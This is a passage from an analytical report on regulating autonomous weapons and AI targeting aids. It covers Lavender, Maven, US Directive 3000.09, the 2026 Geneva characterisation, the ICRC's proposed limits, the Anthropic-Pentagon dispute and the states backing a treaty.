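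Trained people therefore seem less likely to defer to a machine than critics often assume, at least when they can check its advice. The experiments are much weaker evidence about an approver who has a long queue of recommendations, no independent information and a commander waiting for an answer.

### Patriot, Lavender and Maven

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They also blame human failures and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. It is hard to tell how much automation bias contributed, because a crew that received false information from its equipment might have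 fired even after thinking carefully.

The facts about Lavender are more contested. Kahn and colleagues write that Israel used Lavender and another system, Gospel, in Gaza to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises the most serious allegations, which come from an investigation by +972 Magazine. The investigation alleged that the military used Lavender to select over 30,000 targets with minimal human input, and that personnel ignored a 10 per cent false-positive rate. A reader's comment at Schneier on Security quotes a passage from the Israeli study that puts the number of targets above 37,000 and mentions reports that many operators approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

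In its public reply in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists and described its information systems as tools for analysts. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early accounts of operators having only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted.

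At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names on the list in about 206 hours. At an hour each, the same officer would need nearly 18 years of 40-hour weeks. An army that wants to use the whole list quickly has to employ many approvers or give each name very little attention.

But longer checks might not have helped. If the 10 per cent figure means that one name in ten was wrong, 3,000 people on a list of 30,000 should not have been there. An approver who sees only the data the software used has little chance of finding them. In that case the most important judgement came earlier, when a commander set the software's confidence threshold. Whether careful or reckless, that decision covered a whole class of people, and a quick look at each name would have added little to it.

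US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran. The system combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that systems like this were a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that an Army corps had used Maven several years earlier to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003.

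US officials describe the speed openly, but Cooper's official assurance that humans make every final decision does not establish how long an approver spent on each target or what else that person could consult. A faster system could in principle leave more time for judgement. If software cuts the work of assembling evidence from six hours to ten minutes, a commander could spend an hour questioning the evidence and still finish much sooner than before. But the commander could easily lose that hour if headquarters uses the saved time to attack more targets.

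### When each attack is lawful but there are thousands

Shereshevsky considers the growing number of targets a deeper problem than automation bias. The law of armed conflict permits an army to attack enemy forces but does not require it to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. With the lawyer Yuval Shany, Shereshevsky argues that decision-support systems weaken this restraint. In their example, a human-led process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day.

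At that rate the system would produce about 18,000 targets a year. Even if a conscientious officer assessed each of them, nobody may have judged whether to carry out 18,000 attacks in total. The proportionality rule doesn't require that judgement, because it applies to one attack at a time. As one response, Shereshevsky and Shany explore presuming that a strike is unlawful if it relied on a decision-support system and the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another version would allow such strikes only against high-value targets.

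Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. The argument also concerns a kind of judgement that people who approve individual strikes cannot supply, however long they take.

### Should nominal approval count as approval?

The September 2026 characterisation covers only systems that can attack without human intervention, so a system that needs a person's approval for each strike falls outside it, however little that person knows. A July 2024 draft included a clause to prevent this, which extended the description to weapon systems that "require only nominal human input after activation" and so operate without context-appropriate human involvement and judgement. In *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, the campaign group Article 36 supported the clause as a way to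 avoid loopholes and bad-faith interpretations. The adopted characterisation has no such clause.

The table shows how three invented arrangements would fare.

| Arrangement | 2026 wording | With the 2024 clause |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles without approval. The crew has confirmed that no civilian aircraft will be in range that night. | Probably covered | Probably covered |
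| A drone finds a vehicle and shows the operator a blurred picture. It fires only if the operator taps "confirm" within five seconds. | Not covered | Covered, if the tap is nominal |
| Software lists suspected fighters. An officer approves each name in 20 seconds, and a pilot later bombs the address. | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The gun's crew has arguably exercised more judgement than either the drone's operator or the officer with the list, yet only the gun falls within the 2026 wording. The clause would have brought in the drone as well, but probably not the list, because the clause applied to weapon systems and the software applies no force itself. SIPRI warns that bringing decision-support systems into the talks could reopen the question of what an autonomous weapon is and take the group "back to square one". That would be a serious setback after twelve years of negotiation,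 but the risk is a reason to write separate rules for such software rather than to have none.

A more basic objection to the clause is that nobody could determine in advance which weapons it covered. A legal reviewer can see that the drone has a "confirm" button but cannot know how an operator will use it. One operator may watch the vehicle for an hour before tapping, while another may tap within a second of seeing the picture. The same drone would be an autonomous weapon when the second operator used it but not when the first did. Definitions that include "meaningful human control" have the same problem.

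The objection is weaker if "nominal" refers to what the system lets the operator do. Before anyone uses the drone, a reviewer can measure how long the operator has to decide and check whether the screen shows anything besides the recommendation. If the operator has five seconds and one blurred picture, the design gives them little chance to exercise judgement. A narrower clause could cover such systems, and the reviewer could apply it without predicting anyone's behaviour.

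A definition based on a weapon's design would still leave out well-designed systems whose operators rush their approvals. To cover these systems, a rule about approval would have to apply whether or not the weapon counted as autonomous. Armed forces could test compliance by planting false recommendations among genuine ones during exercises, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. If operators approved 48 of 50 false recommendations, their approval would be nominal. The exercise would also have to count the correct recommendations they rejected, since an operator who refused everything would catch every false one.

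## How do national policies and company contracts word the requirement?

An army can immediately order a test of how carefully its officers approve attacks, because the institution that writes its rules also interprets and enforces them. The best-known national rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The edition described here, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update, due by 3 September, that could change any of the clauses below.

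### How the directive sorts weapons

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. The category includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The policy doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop", which people sometimes use to summarise it, and its definition assumes that some weapons will attack without asking an operator first.

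A *semi-autonomous* weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A specific target group must be discrete, so a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies but a model of tank does not. The chair in Geneva made almost the same distinction in September 2026, when he explained the term "specific group" in the adopted characterisation.

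The semi-autonomous category also includes some missiles that find their target after launch. For example, a crew might fire at a frigate 80 kilometres away. The missile flies most of the distance with its seeker off, then switches it on and homes in on a ship. If a ferry has sailed into view, the missile may hit the ferry instead. Under the directive, the missile is semi-autonomous if the crew relies on tactics and procedures to maximise the chance that the frigate is the only target the seeker can see when it switches on. An engineer could not classify the missile from its design documents alone, because the classification depends partly on these tactics and procedures.

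The directive also defines a weapon as autonomous by what it "can" do and as semi-autonomous by what people intend it to do, so one munition could seem to be both. The 2026 Geneva text has the same difficulty with a munition that an officer can send either against six vehicles in an orchard or to search a whole valley. The directive deals with this by requiring any weapon with a mode intended to work autonomously to go through the approval process for autonomous weapons, unless its intended use is one of a few exempt ones. A commander who wants to use an exempt weapon in some other way must get specific approval first.

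Unlike the Geneva characterisation, the directive covers non-lethal force, so it includes an autonomous jammer. It excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system, such as software that only lists targets for people to approve. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions instead, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons.

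### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

This requirement is about design, so a weapon meets it if officers can exercise judgement, whether or not they do so on a particular occasion. A separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to act "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement. The judgement is over "the use of force", which need not mean the choice of each target. A Harpy, the radar-hunting drone from the first section, could therefore meet the requirement even though nobody chooses the radar it dives on.

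The glossary does not define "appropriate", although it defines "operator" and "operating state". The surrounding clauses partly explain the term. A weapon must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise the required judgement.

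If a commander sets a munition to search a valley for two hours and it searches for longer, it has failed one of these requirements. But the commander chose that limit, and no clause would have prevented a ten-hour one. The directive sets no numerical limit on errors either. The glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A commander facing the 18 per cent chance of a false match in the earlier tank example could not use the directive to check whether that is too high.

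The argument for leaving the word open is that no single level of judgement suits every weapon. A ship's crew cannot approve each shot at incoming missiles, while the operator of a drone circling over a town may have an hour to think. A fixed requirement strict enough for the drone would disable the ship's defences, and one loose enough for the ship would let the drone's operator exercise almost no judgement. The United States made a related argument in Geneva, where it preferred a list of relevant factors to the phrase "context-appropriate".

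*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent to the armed services committees in Congress, objects that the phrase is undefined and that the directive "can be rewritten anytime" without a vote in Congress. The need for flexibility does not fully answer this objection. The required level should differ between ships and drones, but the department could still write down a level for each. It could also publish its reasons when it approves a weapon, without restricting commanders any further.

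### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before entering service. Each time, the officials decide whether the design allows enough human judgement. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

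At the earlier stage, the officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that there are plans for realistic testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the later stage, they require a demonstration that the weapon, its controls and the training together allow appropriate judgement, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways.

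If a weapon's algorithms, targets, mission or operating environment change substantially, its approval may no longer cover it and it may need a new review. Moving a tank-hunting munition from a desert to a farming region could therefore require the three officials to review it again, even if its software is unchanged.

Some uses are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
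- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, and that fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by firing only at equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some jammers.

Phalanx, the gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, fits the second of these descriptions as long as someone supervises it. A similar gun that fired at people approaching a base would not, and neither would a Harpy, which searches for targets far from anything it is defending. A lawyer could apply these thresholds to a weapon without asking what "appropriate" means. The directive is fairly precise about which weapons can skip the review but much vaguer about what a weapon must do to pass it.

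The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The requirement for human judgement still applies, but senior officials no longer check that it is met. Congress has enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the 2023 edition added no major new limits,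 but that its flowchart and working group had made a vague procedure clear enough for officials to follow.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepts that the department is serious about having policies and processes, but considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems. Both assessments may be right. An orderly review makes it less likely that a service will buy an autonomous weapon that no senior official has considered, but the public cannot see enough decisions to tell how much judgement the officials then demand.

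*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report in which Congress's audit office found that Pentagon weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects surveyed included target-recognition systems. The guidelines are separate from the senior review, so the finding does not show that anyone skipped that review. But it weakens the assumption that an institution will usually follow a requirement just because it has put it in writing.

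### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain instead puts a similarly open phrase in its definition of the "fully autonomous" weapons it has pledged not to develop. The 2024 definition covers weapons that lack "context appropriate human involvement" or human accountability.

The American and British definitions can classify a weapon like the Harpy differently. It is autonomous under the American definition because it selects and engages targets by itself, so it needs the senior review however carefully people intend to use it. Under the British definition, it is not fully autonomous if the human involvement is appropriate, in which case the pledge does not apply.

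The American and British governments each decide whether the human role is adequate. The American directive at least specifies which officials must decide and at which stages, which the British pledge does not.

The official Dutch definition that Taddeo and Blanchard collected covers only weapons whose attack no human can stop after launch. This threshold is clearer, but it depends on whether a human can intervene, not on the quality of their judgement. A munition with a working abort command falls outside the definition even if its operator knows nothing about the area it is searching. The American definition would still include that munition.

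### Changes in Washington in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, orders the update to the directive. It also requires the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to review the directive every year. The memorandum's general policy is to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", while keeping commanders accountable and making sure systems are reliable and controllable.

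The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, and it does not use the phrase "human judgment". It does not specify who or what takes that action, so software that monitors a weapon and shuts it down might count. Israel and the United States had the same issue in mind in Geneva when they objected to attaching "human" to "control". The memorandum does not require the department to keep or weaken the 2023 wording on judgement, so the update could keep that wording and still comply.

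Five days later a Senate committee finished work on a draft defence bill that would put the standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stricter than the directive's requirement that a system's design *allow* them to do so. An officer who approves a list of names at 20 seconds each might be using a system that meets the design requirement, but under the Senate wording the department would also have to ensure the officer was exercising judgement.

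The draft keeps the word "appropriate" but lists more of what it involves. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, have fail-safes that enable manual control, give controllers adequate data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Read literally, the supervision requirement would be hard to meet for a munition that flies out of radio contact. The records would help an investigator learn what a weapon had detected before it fired. The draft also bans using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, regardless of how "appropriate" is interpreted.

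Much of this came from earlier bills by Democratic senators. The text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would have the department categorise each system by the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks to its own personnel and to civilians. That would give the word "levels" some practical meaning, much like the graded scheme that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, although the department would do the grading. The Office of Senator Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. This phrase is clearer about who answers for an attack than about how much that person must know beforehand.

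According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work as anticipated. That same year, the department proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds in its budget request, which could leave it unable to run the required realistic tests.

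On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill, which draws on the Senate committee's version and the one the House passed in July. The June provisions will bind the department only if they are in the bill that becomes law. A later administration could then still reinterpret "appropriate", but it could not delete the listed safeguards without Congress's approval.

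### The dispute with Anthropic

A company can also try to set the limit in a contract. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, clashed over restrictions on military use of the company's technology, including in fully autonomous weapons. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports that the government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the dispute became a legal battle.

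The wording of such a contract decides whose standard applies. Compare two invented clauses:

1. "The customer shall not use the model to attack any target unless a person has approved that attack."
2. "The customer shall use the model in accordance with all applicable law and department policy on autonomous weapons."

The first wording sets its own threshold. Its meaning would stay the same if the Pentagon rewrote its directive, and a court could apply it without deciding what judgement is appropriate. It also has the usual defects of a fixed rule. It would forbid using the model in a ship's automatic defences, and a tap on a "confirm" button would count as approval.

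The second clause only points to rules that the customer already has to follow. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so this clause permits them too. If the department relaxed the directive, the clause would become more permissive without any change to the contract, unless the contract named a dated edition. The clause still has some value because a breach of department policy would also be a breach of contract, which would give the supplier a legal complaint of its own, though no say in what the policy should be.

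The June memorandum addresses suppliers' power more directly by telling agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must move to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says this rule requires agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and describes it as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute.

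The government has a strong case that a unit under fire should not lose its software because an executive in San Francisco disapproves of the operation, and that voters can remove a president but not a company's board. But agreeing beforehand what a system is for is different from switching it off in the middle of a mission. A supplier could sign the first clause above, keep no technical means of disabling the model, and go to court if it learned of a breach. The memorandum's ban on the ability to disable a system would not obviously cover that arrangement, though a company that insisted on such terms in every negotiation might well be accused of the pattern of conduct that ends contracts.

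If suppliers cannot set limits, the department both uses the weapons and is the main judge of what "appropriate" requires. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the Senate provisions to the same dispute and quotes bill text that would essentially ban applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Congress is a better place than a sales contract to settle a question like this, because a law covers every supplier. But a statute that repeats the department's own phrase leaves much of the interpretation to the department.

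### Who interprets the words

The table sorts the main clauses by whether they set a threshold and who applies them.

| Clause | Does it set its own threshold? | Who decides whether it is met? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No | Senior officials, for weapons that need their review |
| Directive 3000.09: exemptions from senior review | Yes: for example, supervised defence that fires only at equipment | The department, which must document its decision |
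| Britain: "context appropriate human involvement" | No | The government |
| Dutch definition: nobody can stop the attack after launch | Yes | Anyone who can examine the weapon |
| Senate draft: supervision, termination, records | Partly: it names features but not how good they must be | The department, under a duty set by Congress |
| Senate draft: no AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Yes | The department, under a ban set by Congress |
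| Invented contract clause requiring approval of each attack | Yes | The parties, and a court if they disagree |

An open term like "appropriate" can work inside the Pentagon because officials there can settle disagreements about what it means. If an engineer thinks a five-second "confirm" button allows enough judgement and the under secretary for policy disagrees, the weapon doesn't go ahead without a waiver. The next engineer learns from the refusal, and over the years the term can come to have a fairly definite meaning, at least for people with access to the decisions.

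If states put the same phrase in a treaty, they would have no under secretary to decide what it means. Russia could approve the five-second button, Austria could call it a violation, and neither could overrule the other. Each government would set its own precedents, mostly in secret, and a state that read the phrase loosely could use weapons that a stricter state had given up.

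## Should the law use an open standard or fixed limits?

A treaty could avoid arguments over what "appropriate" means by not using such words. Traffic law uses both standards and rules. A *standard*, such as "drive at a speed appropriate to the conditions", leaves the driver to judge what the situation requires, and a court may judge it again later. With a *rule*, or fixed limit, such as "do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour", lawmakers have already made that judgement, and the driver only has to check the speedometer.

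A fixed speed limit forbids some harmless driving, such as doing 60 on an empty road at dawn, and permits some dangerous driving, such as doing 50 past a school in fog. An open standard would produce the right result in both cases if everyone applied it honestly and well. But drivers are poor judges of their own driving, and they can't be sure they have complied until a court agrees.

For autonomous weapons, "exercise appropriate human judgement" is a standard and "never use a weapon that a person's presence can trigger" is a rule.

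### How armies work with "feasible" and "excessive"

IHL already relies heavily on standards. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions and must not cause "excessive" civilian harm, but the law defines neither term numerically. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes such rules as requiring people to make value judgements about a particular situation. A fixed ratio of civilian deaths to enemy soldiers would be easier to check, but the ratio appropriate for attacking a lone rifleman would be wrong for attacking a missile launcher aimed at a city.

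These words are usable partly because the law gives further guidance on them. The CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs. The proportionality rule specifies what an attacker must weigh against civilian harm. Armies have also worked with both words for decades, through manuals, training and legal advisers.

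Courts also have a method for applying an open standard. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, commanders are responsible for harm they should have foreseen, even if they didn't, but not for bad luck.

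None of this makes the words precise, and convictions for disproportionate attacks are rare.

"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" gives a court less guidance than "excessive" does. "Excessive" means excessive compared with the military advantage, but the longer phrase does not specify what the judgement must be good enough for. A treaty could specify this by requiring enough judgement for the person who activates a weapon to anticipate what it will strike and to limit the effects, which is roughly what the ICRC thinks the law already requires. A court could then ask whether a reasonably well-informed commander, with this weapon and this information, could have expected it to strike only lawful targets.

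That would still be a standard, but probably about as usable as "excessive" once armies had some experience with it, which they mostly lack so far. Commanders know fairly well what a shell does to a street, but hardly anyone knows how a new image classifier will label a muddy tractor, so it is unclear what a "reasonably well-informed" commander would know about the classifier.

### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

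The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, either as their only combat function or as one of several. An army may use lasers to measure distances or mark targets, even if they occasionally blind someone, but it must take all feasible precautions to avoid blinding anyone. The protocol combines a fixed limit on one kind of weapon with an open standard for other lasers.

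A similar rule for autonomous weapons might prohibit those specifically designed to kill people. But an autonomous weapon's purpose may depend on a file that specifies its targets. An army could buy a munition designed to attack vehicles and load a target profile for people the night before a battle, without changing the hardware or the original design documents. China's proposal in September to cover only systems "designed primarily" to kill people had this weakness. It was also narrower than the laser protocol, which applies even if blinding is a minor function of the weapon.

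The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines covers mines designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This definition also uses the word "designed", but to describe what sets off the mine, which an inspector can examine without asking why anyone wanted it. The treaty allows a soldier to watch a path and detonate a Claymore mine by hand, but forbids the soldier to attach a tripwire to the same mine and leave.

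The mine ban is therefore a fixed rule about human involvement. It requires a person to decide on each explosion but sets no standard for how well they decide. A soldier who carelessly detonates a Claymore in front of a family violates IHL but not the mine ban.

According to the ICRC, states tried weaker measures before banning anti-personnel mines. A 1907 convention required some sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The CCW's first protocol on landmines followed in 1980, and an amended version in 1996 called for fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states decided that these precautions did not adequately protect civilians from anti-personnel mines and banned those mines in 1997, while anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since then.

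This is good evidence that a fixed limit can succeed where precautions have failed, but weaker evidence that states need one for autonomous weapons now. The mine ban followed decades of casualties, and there is no comparable record for autonomous weapons that target people. Supporters of a ban can point to the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before any army had used them in battle. The ICRC thinks early bans work best partly because nobody has to give up a weapon they already rely on.

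The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does not ban a munition with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and meets other conditions, including electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, which find their own targets, as autonomous weapons, so states have already used a numerical limit to decide which weapons of roughly this kind are acceptable. The number ten is somewhat arbitrary, but it is easy to check whether a munition meets the limit.

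### The ICRC's two limits

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed adding two fixed limits to the Geneva text:

- a ban on LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way;
- a restriction on the use of LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

The ban's wording comes from the mine treaty. The ban applies to weapons designed *or used* in this way, so it would cover the anti-vehicle munition with the new target profile.

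Campaigners have long wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argued for one and cited growing concern about algorithmic bias. Acheson reports that some participants asked for an explicit ban at the informal consultation in January 2026. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called in August for a ban on both targeting people and unpredictable weapons. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) made the case again in December.

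The main legal argument is that a person's status can depend on things that sensors cannot detect. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same movements whether the civilian was stealing for personal gain or to help the enemy. Soldiers may attack the civilian as a fighter only if the theft is meant to help the enemy, and only while it is happening.

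Surrender is also hard to recognise because there is no single agreed sign for it. Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, Canada and the United States as a request to talk. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. The ICRC warns that a swarm unable to recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, and that using it could violate the ban on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that nobody will be left alive).

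The ICRC's August paper adds the risk of these weapons being used outside war. Police forces could adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire them.

The restriction on objects is meant to exclude targets such as borrowed trucks and buses, whose legal status may change before the strike.

Both limits can be applied without measuring anyone's judgement. A reviewer can read the target profile, test whether a person triggers the weapon, and check whether the listed objects are military by nature. If the army has kept the profile, an investigator can do the same after an attack without having to find out how long an officer thought about the intelligence.

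### Where the limits and the standard disagree

Four invented attacks show what this simplicity costs.

| Attack | The ICRC's two limits | A standard of human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| An officer sends a Harpy to hunt for enemy radars without reading any of the intelligence. | Allowed | Probably a breach |
| A munition hunts for tanks along a road full of civilian traffic. | Allowed | A breach if the user cannot foresee what it will hit |
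| A gun fires at anyone who enters a fenced strip of land. Its users have checked that no civilians can get in. | Forbidden, because people trigger it | Possibly acceptable |
| A munition hunts for commandeered lorries in a desert with no civilians. | Forbidden, because lorries are not military by nature | Possibly acceptable |

The fixed limits do not cover the carelessness in the Harpy attack. They also do not prevent false matches on the busy road, because a profile that describes only tanks can still match some tractors. They do not apply to software that only recommends targets, because it is not a LAWS.

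The ICRC would deal with the busy road through other parts of its proposal, such as confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians. Although the ICRC is the best-known advocate of fixed limits, some of these other parts are open standards. A user would have to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", and people would have to be able to supervise the weapon as far as is feasible.

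The two-tier approach also combines fixed limits with open standards, using limits for the prohibited weapons and often standards for the rest. If the prohibited group is clear, a dispute over "appropriate" judgement matters less, because the most dangerous weapons are already unlawful.

The gun and the desert munition show the opposite problem, that fixed limits can forbid attacks that might be lawful. The ICRC thinks its ban would have little downside because armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people.

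The restriction on objects could have greater drawbacks, especially for defence against small drones. A shop-bought quadcopter is a civilian object. It arguably becomes military by nature when a grenade is attached, but an identical one that only films trenches for artillery crews is a military objective because of its use. An autonomous gun protecting the trench may be unable to tell these drones apart. States could add an exception for defence against uncrewed aircraft, but every exception creates another boundary open to legal dispute.

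Fixed limits also have difficult borderline cases. Suppose a treaty bans target profiles that "represent" people, and a munition homes in on the radios that infantry carry. A government might say that the munition targets military equipment, but the profile arguably represents people because a soldier is carrying each radio. The ban would probably cover this munition, but somebody would first have to interpret "represent".

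The limits also allow a munition to destroy a tank with four people inside but forbid it to shoot one of them after they climb out, which is morally strange. This distinction is a sensible precaution against mistakes, because someone leaving a tank may be surrendering. It fits less well with the argument from dignity, since the crew inside the tank also die because something matched a profile.

### What opponents answer

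Governments that oppose a treaty mostly reject new binding rules in general. They argue that IHL already forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who surrender, so nobody may use an autonomous weapon in situations where it cannot respect these rules, and they see no reason to ban it where it can.

The ICRC answers that states have also used weapons treaties to renounce some weapons that they might occasionally have used lawfully, after weighing the weapons' military usefulness against their risks. For example, using an anti-personnel mine in a remote, fenced valley could comply with the general rules, but the mine ban makes no exception for it.

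That shows that states may go beyond IHL, but not that they should do so here. A sceptic can add that technology might make a fixed limit outdated. If a weapon could one day recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened soldier, a ban on targeting people would still prohibit it, while a standard could allow it. Supporters of the ban would then have to rely on the argument from dignity or on the risk that police forces and armed groups would misuse the weapon.

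The military objection is that an army that gives up a useful weapon may have to fight one that has not. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers have been reluctant to renounce mines before their potential adversaries do. Even if a treaty's rule is fixed and clear, states can still leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban.

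### Which governments want a treaty?

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding CCW protocol in 2026, according to the legal news service JURIST. Most governments at the Review Conference that November agreed with their main argument, that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia says existing international humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel has also regarded existing law as adequate, and India has long called a binding instrument premature.

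China has proposed banning only weapons that have all five traits it lists, and in late 2025 it wanted states to agree on a characterisation before they negotiated a treaty. The consensus of September 2026 arguably meets that condition, so China could now support a treaty, but perhaps only one that prohibits almost no weapons.

The number of states supporting negotiations has grown. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states, quoted on the Automated Decision Research page, which called the rolling text "a sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to begin. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that support rose to over 70 states during the March 2026 session. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them. Midway through the Review Conference, the campaign published a higher total in *98 States support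 a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

These totals do not all measure the same thing. The 42 states endorsed a particular text as a starting point. The 98, according to JURIST, supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and being open to negotiation commits a government to very little.

Resolutions in the UN General Assembly have drawn even wider support, but their texts are weaker. In 2025, 156 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution asking the Geneva group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for that year's resolution, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The committee sends its resolutions to the full Assembly for a final vote, but neither vote obliges a state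 to change its weapons.

### The decision of November 2026

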